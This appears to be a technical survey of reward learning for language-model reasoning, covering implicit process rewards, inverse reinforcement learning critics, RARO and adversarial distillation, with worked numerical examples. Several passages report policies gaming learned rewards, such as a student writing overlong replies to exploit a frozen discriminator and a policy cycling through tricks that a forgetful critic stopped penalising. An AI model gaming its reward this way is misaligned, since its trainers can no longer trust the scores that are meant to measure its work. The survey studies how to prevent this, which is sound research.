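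Let c = 1, and suppose that after "4 × 12 =" the reference model writes 48 or 46 with equal probability, while π_φ writes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the two models agreed on everything up to that point, the rewards so far sum to zero. Writing 48 then earns log 1.8 = +0.59, and writing 46 earns log 0.2 = −1.61. The exponential average of these scores is the log of the average ratio, log((1.8 + 0.2)/2) = 0, as the theorem requires. Their plain average is −0.51 and their maximum is +0.59. Yuan and colleagues prove that the exponential average always lies between the plain average and the maximum, the two estimates that earlier methods obtained by sampling many continuations from every step.

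The theorem has less content than it may appear to, because it uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one. It therefore holds for any two language models, including a reference model and a copy of it trained to imitate demonstrations. It guarantees that the token rewards are consistent with the final score, but the quality of that score depends on how well π_φ was trained. The paper's experiments are encouraging on this point, since adding labels for individual steps to the training data did not make the critic better at picking out correct solutions.

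Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used this score for reinforcement learning under the name PRIME. The policy, π_φ and π_ref all start as copies of the same model, so every reward is zero before the first update. In each round:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a verifier grades them.
2. The algorithm drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
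3. It trains π_φ on the verifier's grades.
4. It combines the token rewards with the verifier's own reward and updates the policy.

The training loop uses no expert demonstrations after the initial fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples than training on the verifier's reward alone, and that updating π_φ along with the policy was key to its success.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the ratio to agents that act over many steps. The reference model is the previous version of the policy. The critic learns from pairs of attempts, one better than the other, instead of from right-or-wrong labels, so the method can be used on tasks with graded outcomes.

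### rePIRL: learning the expert's distribution directly

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, return to demonstrations. They don't fine-tune a copy to stand in for the expert. Their critic is a language model with an extra output that gives each token a reward r_φ, and they assume that the expert writes a trace with probability

p(y) = exp(r_φ(y)) / Z,

where r_φ(y) is the sum of the token rewards. This is an energy-based model: any scoring function can define a probability distribution if one divides by the right constant. The constant Z, or partition function, is the sum of exp(r_φ) over every possible text.

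The critic should make the demonstrations as probable as possible, so training maximises the average of r_φ(y) over the expert's traces minus log Z. Without the second term, the critic could raise this objective by assigning every text a huge reward. But Z can't be computed, because it sums over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens.

The gradient offers a way out. The derivative of log Z is the average derivative of r_φ over texts drawn from p itself, so each update raises the reward of expert traces and lowers the reward of texts that the critic currently rates highly. Drawing texts from p is also infeasible, so Wu and colleagues draw them from the policy and correct for the difference with an importance weight:

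w(y) = exp(r_φ(y)) / π(y).

Imagine a world with only three texts.

| Text | π | exp(r_φ) | Weight w | Share of the downward push if each appears once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 71% |

Here Z is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.0. The average weight of texts sampled from the policy is also 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.0, so Z can be estimated by sampling. In a batch with one of each text, the critic lowers the reward of text 3 the most, because that reward is too high relative to how often the policy writes the text. As the policy learns to write texts with high rewards, the weights approach 1.

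The weights can differ greatly between real traces. If two failed attempts have equal total reward and log-probabilities of −40 and −60, their weights differ by a factor of e²⁰, nearly 500 million, and the critic learns almost entirely from the less likely one. Wu and colleagues work with logarithms and normalise within each batch, which prevents numerical overflow but not this imbalance. The weighting still did better in their tests than replacing it with extra policy updates. They also use a trace's average token reward in the critic's loss instead of the total, to discourage reward hacking.

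They prove that the ideal objective is equivalent to training a discriminator of AIRL's form on whole traces. At its optimum, r_φ therefore equals log p_E plus a constant, as f does in AIRL. The policy is trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. A weight of 1 on this bonus would make the expert's distribution optimal, but they use 0.001, which pushes the policy much harder towards the texts with the highest reward. Entropy fell from about 0.80 to 0.11 over two epochs, much as it did under ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifier.

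Wu and colleagues describe rePIRL as the first work to generalise inverse reinforcement learning to language-model reasoning, but *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search* (2025) had already trained a reasoning policy and a token critic by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They distinguish rePIRL from Inverse-RLignment and similar alignment methods, which score a response as a single action. A more recent method of this kind, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng et al., 2026), learns a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harmful request.

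### The verifier inside rePIRL

The rePIRL algorithm takes an outcome reward as input and grades every attempt with it, although Wu and colleagues present the method as learning from expert trajectories alone. The algorithm adds attempts with the right answer to the expert's traces as good examples and counts only failed attempts as policy data. R-AIRL does the same sorting by answer agreement. This sorting breaks the derivation, because the samples that estimate Z no longer include the policy's successes.

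They added relabelling because adversarial training was unstable without it, and it matters to the results. With a three-billion-parameter policy, rePIRL averaged 33.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Without relabelling it averaged 31.7%, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward with no critic. The evidence is thin, because much of the gap comes from two more correct answers on a 30-question competition, and the variant without relabelling did better on one of the five benchmarks. Even so, these results don't suggest that the expert's traces alone were enough to make the critic useful.

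Their "PRM only" run (PRM stands for process reward model, their term for the critic) shows that a critic can pass on what it learned, partly from a verifier, to a policy that receives no grades, but it doesn't show that the critic can do without a verifier. In the main runs, the policy's reward is the verifier's grade plus the critic's score at a weight of 0.05 or 0.1. In the "PRM only" run, they dropped the grade from the policy's reward, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 13.6% over the untrained model. But they don't mention dropping the grade from the critic's training, either in describing the experiment or in the appendices on training details and ablations. Those appendices also describe a filter that removes problems on which the policy's accuracy is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and this filter needs a verifier too.

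A related experiment is more informative about practical use. Wu and colleagues froze a trained critic and used it to train a new policy on the MATH dataset without a verifier's grades. The policy did about as well as one trained with a verifier, but they had to penalize answers in the wrong format to prevent reward hacking.

### When PRIME's reward is valid

Wu and colleagues also examine PRIME's ratio, and prove that it can serve as a reward both for single tokens and for whole traces only under two conditions:

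- The outcome reward is the total reward of the whole trace.
- Each token's reward equals the change in value, meaning expected future reward, that the token brings about.

They regard the first as especially demanding. If the only label is whether the final answer is correct, token rewards can only divide that label among the tokens. The rewards cannot reflect qualities that the label leaves out, such as whether a step is sound or concise.

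Attempt B shows the effect. Its answer is right, so training pushes its total score up, say to +3. If the critic gives the false "46" a reward of −2, the other tokens must add up to +5, and much of that may well go to the token that completes the second slip. The token scores from R-AIRL's critic don't have to sum to a set total.

How serious the objection is depends on what one wants from a process reward. Yuan and colleagues define it as the change in expected outcome, so for them the second condition is a choice rather than a flaw. Such a PRIME reward tracks correct answers, and tracks sound reasoning only to the extent that sound steps make correct answers more likely.

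### Giving the model the answer

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, build a ratio that needs neither demonstrations of reasoning nor a separately trained critic. They need only the correct answer to each question, and their token signal is

log π(yₜ | x⁺, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x⁺ is the question with the correct answer included in the prompt. A token scores well if the current policy finds it more likely when told the answer than the frozen reference copy does without being told.

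Bayes' rule suggests why this might work. If the two models were identical, and if reading the answer in the prompt had exactly the effect of conditioning on it, the signal would equal

log P(answer | x, y₁ … yₜ) − log P(answer | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

A token that raised the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.5 would get a reward of log 2, or about +0.69. Much like PRIME's reward, this reflects a change in expected outcome, but it comes from the model's own probabilities. In practice, the policy drifts away from the reference copy during training, and this drift also affects the reward.

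Piao and Park keep the signal on a short leash. The main reward is a single score for the whole trace, based on how likely the policy finds the reference answer after reading its own reasoning, an approach that *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies in several variants. Standardising within the group gives each trace an advantage A. The token signal only adjusts how that advantage spreads over the trace. They standardise it within the trace, clip extreme values and rescale it to a weight ω between −1 and 1. The advantage of each token is then

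A + λ|A|ω,

with λ = 0.1 in their best runs. If four tokens have weights of 1, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.8 in a trace with A = 1.73, their advantages are 1.90, 1.76, 1.66 and 1.59. A token can gain or lose at most a tenth of the trace's advantage, and a bad token in a good trace still gets reinforced.

They found that looser control did harm. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent.

| Token signal | Maths and science | General knowledge |
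|---|---|---|
| None | 31.49 | 36.37 |
| Added without limits | 31.93 | 34.31 |
| Clipped and unable to reverse the sign of A | 33.97 | 37.04 |

Without limits, the policy repeatedly moved sharply away from the reference copy during training, although fewer than 5% of tokens were extreme enough to need clipping. The version with limits brought a modest 2.48-point improvement in maths and science. More than half of that came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, or four more correct answers out of 40.

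Piao and Park caution that the signal may respond to wording, formatting or hints of the answer instead of a token's real contribution. Attempt B's two slips show how this could happen. A policy that knows the answer is 28 has some reason to expect "48" after "4 × 12 =", so the first slip, "46", may well score badly. But knowing the answer also makes the second slip, "28" after "46 − 20 =", far more likely. If its probability rose from 0.05 to 0.9, this false result would score +2.89, probably the highest in the trace.

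## Training a critic alongside the policy

A critic that stays fixed while the policy trains has learned only from text that the policy wrote earlier. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell a chat model's replies from a student model's, froze it, and used its scores to train the student further. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the chat model's replies to the test prompts averaged 329. The discriminator had probably never trained on student replies that long, so it had not learned to score them low. When Ye and colleagues kept training the discriminator on the student's latest replies, the student's replies did not become excessively long.

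R-AIRL, PRIME and rePIRL also update their critics during training, but they sort or grade the policy's attempts by final answer. Cai and colleagues update their critic without final-answer labels.

### The trace as a latent variable

Cai and colleagues call their method Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization, or RARO. Its training data are questions q with expert answers a, and no expert traces. The policy writes a trace z and then an answer, with joint probability π(a, z | q). Imitating the expert would mean raising the probability of the expert's answer,

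π(a | q) = Σ_z π(a, z | q),

where the sum runs over every trace that could come before that answer. The trace is a latent variable, which means that the model contains it but the data do not. Nobody can compute the sum, because there are far too many possible traces. For the baker's question, sampling gives a fair estimate: if two of eight attempts end in 28, π(28 | q) is around 0.25. For a poem, no attempt will ever reproduce the expert's text, so the estimate is always zero.

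RARO instead learns a reward r(a, q) for answers. It looks for the reward whose best policy gives the expert's answers a high probability. With a KL penalty of weight β, that best policy has the form already familiar from likelihood-ratio rewards:

π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q),

where Z(q) makes the probabilities sum to one.

In training, the penalty covers the trace as well as the answer, but the reward depends on the answer alone. The formula for π* therefore multiplies the probability of every trace that ends in 28 by the same factor. Attempts A and B from the baker's example both end in 28, so if the reference model writes A three times as often as B, the ideal policy does too. Sound reasoning can still become more common overall, but only because it reaches the expert's answer more often than unsound reasoning.

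### The expert term and the policy term

The logarithm of the formula is log π_ref + r/β − log Z. The first part doesn't depend on the reward. The derivative of log Z is the average derivative of r/β over answers drawn from π*. The log-probability of the expert's answer therefore has the gradient

(1/β) · [ ∇r(expert's answer) − average of ∇r(a′) over answers a′ from π* ].

Each update raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the policy's answers. To see how the two terms balance, suppose the reward is a table with one entry per answer, and π* currently spreads its answers to the baker's question as follows.

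| Answer | Probability under π* | Expert term | Policy term | Net push on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.25 | +1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 26 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 68 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

As the reward for 28 rises, the policy becomes more likely to give that answer, and the updates to the reward shrink to zero as the probability approaches 1. If the expert answered 28 only nine times out of ten, the updates would reach zero at a probability of 0.9. The reward stops changing when the policy gives each answer as often as the expert does, so it again measures how closely the policy resembles the expert, this time in its answers.

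The gradient of rePIRL has the same two terms, with importance weights to correct for sampling from the policy. Cai and colleagues use the current policy's answers in place of answers from π* without this correction, arguing that reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards π*. This approximation is loose at their setting of β = 0.001, where π* would boost an answer that scores 0.60 about 22,000 times as much as one that scores 0.59. No real training run gets near such a policy.

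### A critic that writes its own reasoning

A language model reads the question and one answer, reasons in writing, and then labels the answer "expert" or "policy". Cai and colleagues define the reward r(a, q) as the probability that the label is "expert".

One gradient term should raise the probability that the critic labels an expert answer "expert". The other should lower the probability of that label for a policy answer, which is the same as raising the probability of "policy". The critic receives a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one, so GRPO can train it in the same way as the policy. The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever the critic labels its answer "expert".

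Rewarding a critic for correct labels has a different effect from the cross-entropy loss used to train an ordinary discriminator. For example, suppose the expert gives an answer with probability 0.2 and the policy gives it with probability 0.05. Cross-entropy is lowest when the critic assigns 0.8 to "expert". But a critic rewarded for correct labels that says "expert" with probability c gets an average reward proportional to 0.2c + 0.05(1 − c), which is highest at c = 1. Training on this reward therefore pushes the critic towards all-or-nothing verdicts rather than graded ones. When the two probabilities are equal, every value of c gives the same average reward, so the reward favours neither verdict. This fits the drift towards random guessing that Cai and colleagues saw as their policy improved.

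Judging one answer at a time can still work. The judge in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* does this, but it outputs a single token without writing any reasoning. The policy's reward is the probability of that token rather than a sampled label. On four-digit multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, but its scores tended to be higher for answers closer to the correct product. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% when trained on a verifier.

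Noise may explain much of the difference. Suppose a critic's probabilities for two answers are 0.52 and 0.48. Reading the probabilities directly shows the 0.04 gap. Sampled labels are either 1 or 0, so it takes about 300 per answer before the noise in the comparison is as small as the gap. Some of RARO's trouble with single answers may therefore have come from sampling the labels.

### Comparing a pair, with the option of a tie

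Cai and colleagues instead solved the problem by showing the critic the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. They call such a critic relativistic. It is not told which answer is whose, and it gives one of three verdicts: answer 1, answer 2 or a tie. These verdicts are the rewards on their two mathematical tasks.

| Verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
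| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

If the critic is 54% sure that answer 1 is the expert's, choosing it earns 0.54 on average, so declaring a tie at 0.55 pays better. At 56% the choice pays better. An ideal critic would reach its confidence by Bayes' rule, under which the odds that answer 1 is the expert's are

[p_E(a₁) / π(a₁)] ÷ [p_E(a₂) / π(a₂)].

A confidence of 55% corresponds to odds of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so the ideal critic declares a tie unless one answer's expert-to-policy ratio is at least 1.22 times the other's. For poetry, Cai and colleagues set the critic's tie reward to 0.5. An ideal critic's guess between two answers averages at least 0.5, so it gains nothing by declaring a tie.

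The policy gains from ties too. If the critic is 54% sure and has to choose, the policy scores 0.46 on average, compared with 0.6 for a tie. A choice always splits 1 point between the two roles, while a tie gives them 1.15 in total, so both score more from a tie once the answers are hard to tell apart. Cai and colleagues found that the critic declared a tie in about 70% of its verdicts after roughly 150 steps.

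When most attempts tie, the ties have little direct influence on the policy, because RARO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose 16 attempts at a question produce 11 ties, two wins and three losses for the policy against the expert. The mean reward is 0.54, so the advantages are +0.06 for a tie, +0.46 for a win and −0.54 for a loss.

For a question with one right answer and a reliable expert, the ideal pairwise critic acts as a verifier. A wrong answer loses to the expert's and earns 0. A right answer is identical to the expert's, so it ties and earns 0.6. But if the question is too hard for the critic, its confidence stays near 50% for every answer, so right and wrong answers both tie and the policy learns nothing. Worse, a wrong answer that the critic mistakes for the expert's earns 1, more than any answer that ties.

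The exact tie rewards seem to matter little. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% when Cai and colleagues varied the critic's tie reward from 0.52 to 0.60 and the policy's from 0.2 to 0.6. Their derivation covers only a critic that scores one answer, so it doesn't determine these values. They added the second answer and the tie rewards to make training work.

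### One Countdown puzzle

In Cai and colleagues' version of Countdown, the goal is to write an expression that uses each of four given whole numbers once and equals 24. The AI model GPT-5 wrote the expert answers, and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve.

One puzzle has the numbers 20, 45, 10 and 23. The critic's prompt asks which of two answers is *correct*, although its reward depends on which one is the expert's. The answers are:

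1. (45 − 23) + (20/10)
2. (20 + 45 × 2) − 23

The critic calculates 22 + 2 = 24 for the first answer. For the second, it gets 90, then 110, then 87, so it chooses the first. If the first answer is the expert's, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the policy earns 0. The critic misses another error in the second answer, which uses a 2 that is not among the four numbers and leaves out the 10.

This oversight would matter if the policy answered "(45 − 23) + 2", which equals 24 but leaves out two of the numbers. The table shows the rewards that three answers would earn from a verifier, a critic that checks only the arithmetic, and a critic that also checks which numbers are used.

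| Policy's answer | Verifier | Critic checks arithmetic | Critic also checks numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20 + 45 × 2) − 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (45 − 23) + 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (20/10) + (45 − 23) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Joint training moves the critic from the third column to the fourth. The critic receives 0.55 each time it scores the second answer as a tie, but would receive 1 if it detected the missing numbers. Once it detects them, the rewards it gives the policy match the verifier's except in scale. The last row assumes that the critic cannot identify the expert's answers by stylistic habits, such as a preferred order of terms.

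The critic receives only the final expressions, not the reasoning that led to them. For the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, a trained policy made nineteen failed attempts before it found 48/(19 − (11 + 6)), which is correct. The policy also described the results 36, 41.459 and 50 as "too low" for a target of 24 and tried one failed expression three times, but neither these mistakes nor the number of failed attempts affected its reward.

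### What the critic compares in mathematics and poetry

DeepMath has about 103,000 problems with reference answers and example reasoning traces. Cai and colleagues discarded the traces, which RARO doesn't use, and kept the questions and answers. Their verifier-trained baseline checks the policy's answers against the same reference answers. So in the mathematics experiments, RARO has the reference answers but not the checking program, and the experiments test how well a critic can recover a reward that the researchers already know.

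The critic's input doesn't identify the reference answer, so the critic usually has to solve the problem itself. In one example, it compares two values for a double integral over a wedge of a disc. It converts the integral to polar coordinates, gets π, and picks the answer that matches. A critic that works this way can't judge answers much more reliably than it can solve the problems.

The critic may also identify the reference answer by its format instead of its correctness. If reference answers tend to be exact fractions and the policy writes decimals, a correct decimal can earn 0. This problem fades once the policy adopts the reference format, and a bare answer can contain far fewer such cues than a full solution.

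In poetry, the expert's answer is a published poem, and GPT-5 wrote the prompt for it afterwards. The critic's reasoning explains its verdicts less well in this domain. Comparing two poems about sudden death, it first describes Poem 2 as drawing directly on the *Titanic* disaster, later states that Poem 2 doesn't explicitly use tragedy, and then prefers Poem 2. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to extract a stable set of criteria from the critic, and that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

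### One model in both roles

The policy and the critic are the same language model with different prompts. A training step runs as follows:

1. The model, as policy, writes several traces and answers for each question in a batch.
2. As critic, it compares each answer with the expert's, and the verdicts set the policy's rewards.
3. The algorithm assembles pairs for training the critic, half from the new answers and half from a store of all earlier ones.
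4. The model judges these pairs and earns the critic's rewards.
5. A single GRPO update on the combined batch adjusts the shared weights.

Sharing one model between the critic and the policy saves memory and avoids separate updates. Cai and colleagues measured 310 seconds per step for RARO on Countdown, compared with 270 for training on a verifier. On DeepMath, the times were 330 and 250 seconds. RARO also needs more steps, because the critic has to learn before its verdicts are of much use.

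Sharing one model between the policy and the critic also makes it harder to tell why the policy improves. The critic's reward is verifiable, because the researchers know which answer in each pair is the expert's. In mathematics the model earns a reward of 1 for picking the reference answer out of two, and the surest way to do that is to solve the problem. On DeepMath the critic role has eight-ninths of the weight in the training objective. The model could therefore get better at mathematics by training as a critic, even if its verdicts don't help the policy. This effect is probably small, because with two separate models the policy still reached 39.4% on DeepMath, compared with 41.3% for the shared model and 29.6% before training.

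### Generative adversarial distillation

Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, train a discriminator that writes nothing. Their method is generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, D. It reads the prompt and the complete reply. For a teacher reply and a student reply to the same prompt, its loss is

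−log σ(D(teacher) − D(student)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking things by paired comparisons. If the teacher's reply scores 2.0 and the student's 0.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If both score the same, the loss is 0.69.

RARO's critic needs both answers in front of it to reach a verdict. GAD's discriminator scores each reply separately, and the pair appears only in its loss. Bayes' rule shows what the ideal discriminator learns. The log odds that reply 1 is the teacher's are log(p_T/π) for reply 1 minus log(p_T/π) for reply 2, where p_T is the teacher's probability of writing the reply. The loss is therefore lowest when

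D = log(p_T / π) + a constant for each prompt.

This is the logit of an ordinary ideal discriminator, apart from the constant. Comparing pairs may make training steadier, but it doesn't change what the ideal score measures.

The student's reward for a reply is the discriminator's score, D, and GRPO compares the rewards of the student's eight replies to each prompt. A constant shared by all eight rewards cancels out in this comparison, so subtracting the teacher's score from each would make no difference. The discriminator then updates on the same eight replies.

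Before adversarial training starts, Ye and colleagues run one epoch of warm-up, in which they fine-tune the student on the teacher's replies and train the discriminator on the same prompts. Without the student's warm-up, the discriminator can tell the student's replies from the teacher's too easily to give useful feedback, and without its own warm-up it starts out too weak. GPT-4o rated a seven-billion-parameter student's replies to the test prompts at 50.8 with both warm-ups, 49.7 without the student's and 49.0 without the discriminator's. The last score is about what supervised fine-tuning reached alone.

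Updating the discriminator prevented 1,300-token replies, but it didn't make the student match the teacher's length. The same student's replies averaged 345 tokens before training and 414 after GAD, further from the teacher's 329. Supervised fine-tuning brought the average to 320. Length is easy to detect, so a discriminator that measured resemblance to the teacher well should have penalised the drift. Ye and colleagues also chose which saved model to report partly by whether its replies were of acceptable length, so the method did not control length on its own.

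### Judging slices of a trace

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, have the critic read the reasoning trace, not just the final answer. They cut the trace at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore", then merge the pieces into slices of up to about 320 tokens. For each slice, the critic writes a brief analysis, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reasoning is sound, and a short explanation. A 128-token limit often cuts off the explanation, but it shortened training from 43 hours to 19 without lowering accuracy.

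The policy's reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer, based on an answer key, plus the proportion of slices that the critic approves. If the critic judged the baker's example correctly, attempt A would earn 2. Attempt B, whose only slice is faulty, would earn 1 for its final answer. A longer trace with a wrong answer and four sound slices out of five would earn 0.8, so the policy can learn even from a group in which every attempt has a wrong answer. Every token in a trace still gets the same total reward, and Liu and colleagues note that this averaging makes the credit for individual slices less precise.

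The critic gives one verdict per slice, but its training attaches three different meanings to a "yes".

| Source of the label | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| The OpenAI model o4-mini judges slices of traces by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, before joint training | The slice is sound |
| The slice comes from a reference trace or from the policy | The slice belongs to the reference set |
| The answer key marks the end of the policy's trace | The trace reached the right answer |

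These labels can contradict one another. If a policy trace has four sound slices and an error in the fifth that makes the answer wrong, the soundness labels would be four yeses and a no, while the other two sources would give five noes. A reference slice that contains an error would get a no for soundness but a yes for belonging to the reference set.

The results on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 hard problems, show what each source adds. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over 30 runs.

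| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer key only | 56.3 |
| Plus an untuned critic, frozen | 56.7 |
| Plus a critic trained on o4-mini's labels, frozen | 58.6 |
| The same critic, updated on answer correctness | 59.4 |
| The same critic, updated on reference or policy | 60.2 |
| The same critic, updated on both | 61.3 |

A critic that learned only from o4-mini's judgements accounts for nearly half of the five-point gain over the answer key. Adding either kind of joint training raises accuracy by less than 3.3 points, the equivalent of one problem, so it is uncertain which kind is better. It is still interesting that authorship labels helped at all. The policies are smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they already write much like the reference traces. This left little difference in style to detect, so the critic may have had to rely more on the quality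 of the reasoning.

Some of the critic's verdicts do depend on content. One slice contains the claim that every multiple of 4 is a difference of two positive squares, and the critic rejected it and gave 4 itself as a counterexample. Another slice contains a proposed pattern in a sequence, followed by the observation that two terms break it. The critic rejected this slice for a lack of rigour, which is a more doubtful verdict because testing a guess and finding it false is sound reasoning. A policy that loses reward for doing this may learn to explore less.

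Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy without an answer key, stopping each trace after three slices and using only the critic's verdicts. The policy reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after six hours, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours with the answer key alone. This is promising for proofs and other work with no short answer to check, but the critic still started from o4-mini's judgements.

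In another experiment, the critic trained on style alone. It first learned to tell traces by Google's Gemini from traces by DeepSeek-R1, then trained alongside the policy on partial traces. Ten people with technical training compared 200 of the policy's slices with Gemini's. They picked out the Gemini slice 82.3% of the time before the policy was trained and 55.9% afterwards, which is close to chance. The policy never trained on Gemini traces, so it could have learned the style only from the critic's scores.

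## Keeping the critic and the policy in balance

The critic is trained on data from the policy, and the policy's reward comes from the critic, so a fault in one soon damages the other. To test how much RARO depends on its stabilising parts, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. The table gives accuracy on 635 held-out problems, where the untrained model scored 29.6%.

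| Version | Accuracy (%) | What the training logs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 | Ties settle at about 70% of verdicts |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 | – |
| No tie option | 38.6 | – |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 | The policy's reward varies widely between steps |
| Critic gives verdicts without reasoning | 35.9 | Every verdict becomes a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 | The critic's reward swings from about step 300, then every verdict becomes a tie |

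Cai and colleagues describe all five drops as significant, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the errors are independent, a drop must reach about 5.4 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drops for the replay buffer and the critic's reasoning are at least that large. Pairwise comparison probably matters too, but the evidence for ties and the shared model is weak. The standard errors come from resampling the test problems, so they leave out variation between training runs.

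### A critic that is too strong

If RARO's critic picks out the expert's answer every time, all 16 of the policy's attempts at a question earn a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from that group. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) notes that the policy can still learn from other questions, so one such group is not a collapse. Training stalls only if most groups keep earning all zeros.

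A critic that outputs a number can separate expert chains from the policy's attempts perfectly and still rank those attempts, as long as its scores don't bunch together at the bottom of the scale. If it gives two attempts D = 0.01 and D = 0.001, the logit rewards are −4.6 and −6.9, a clear difference. Under the formula −log(1 − D), which some adversarial methods use, the rewards are 0.010 and 0.001. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges that small gap, but it also enlarges gaps that are only noise. When the critic's scores are bunched together, the policy can therefore train as strongly on meaningless differences as on real ones.

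In work on simulated robots, a critic easily became perfect. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, used adversarial imitation to train a humanoid to walk, paused the policy at three stages, and retrained the discriminator against it. The discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 iterations, and its predictions for the policy's motions fell rapidly to zero.

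Yet adversarial imitation still taught the humanoid to move. Diwan and colleagues' method avoids the contest between policy and discriminator by learning a fixed reward in advance from noisy copies of the expert's motions, but its average pose error was higher than the adversarial method's on four of six motions. They consider it an open question why adversarial training works so well, and suggest that the discriminator may never become perfect because its inputs keep changing.

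Researchers who train language models with critics use several methods to keep the critic from getting too far ahead:

- **Matching the sizes.** Ye and colleagues got their best results when the discriminator was as large as the student. With a seven-billion-parameter discriminator, their three-billion-parameter student scored 47.8, compared with 48.9 for equal sizes. For a larger student the difference was only 0.3 points.
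- **Changing the loss.** The pairwise loss gave the three-billion-parameter student 48.9, and ordinary cross-entropy gave it 47.9.
- **Pausing the critic.** *Right in the Right Way* updates its discriminator only when accuracy on the latest batch falls below a threshold. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) decides when to hold the discriminator still from a moving average of the policy's adversarial reward over three updates.
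- **Softening the labels.** *TAD* (2026), a method for robot policies, trains its discriminator towards 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student instead of 1 and 0.

Softened labels limit how extreme the scores get but don't spread them out. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.1 (a logit of −2.2) for anything the teacher never produces, so all such samples still get the same reward.

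R-AIRL instead trains the critic more than the policy. Fanconi and colleagues warn that one critic update per policy update leaves the critic under-trained, which makes its rewards noisy and easy to exploit. They train the critic alone for 250 steps, then give it three updates for each policy update and twice the policy's learning rate. The approaches probably differ because their critics learn from different labels. Telling a model's text from a person's is easy, so a critic with that task tends to learn faster than the policy, whereas R-AIRL's critic has to predict which traces reach the right answer.

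### A critic that forgets

A critic's negatives are the policy samples it trains on, and the learned reward depends on which samples are chosen. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for GAD, Ye and colleagues' method. If q is the distribution of the negatives, the ideal reward is log(p_T / q) plus a constant for each prompt, with q in place of the current student's probability. GAD draws all its negatives from the latest version of the student, so q and the ideal reward change after every update.

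This can make a policy cycle between different kinds of bad reply. Ma and colleagues consider a student with three kinds of reply: correct answers, hallucinations and unhelpful refusals. The probabilities below are invented. The student used to hallucinate half the time, lost reward for it, and now refuses instead. The last two columns give the ideal score when all the negatives are current and when half are old.

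| Reply | Teacher | Student earlier | Student now | Current negatives only | Half old negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| Hallucination | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | +0.92 | −1.65 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 | −2.45 | −1.92 |

With current negatives only, hallucinations score higher than correct answers, because the student now produces them less often than the teacher does. The student therefore drifts back to hallucinating, the critic learns to penalise that again, and refusals recover. When half the negatives are old, both bad replies score well below the correct one. (A real critic keeps some of what it learned earlier, so its scores would lie somewhere between the two columns.)

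Cai and colleagues saw this kind of cycling when they ran RARO without its replay buffer, a store of earlier answers that supplies half of the critic's training pairs. They suggest that the policy rotated through a set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. Only the critic trains on the buffer, so the policy still learns from fresh attempts and its training remains on-policy.

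RARO's buffer keeps every past answer, so the share of answers that use an old trick shrinks as training continues. Suppose the policy used a trick for 50 steps and then dropped it. If the critic samples the buffer evenly, answers using that trick make up about 8% of its batch at step 300 and 4% at step 600.

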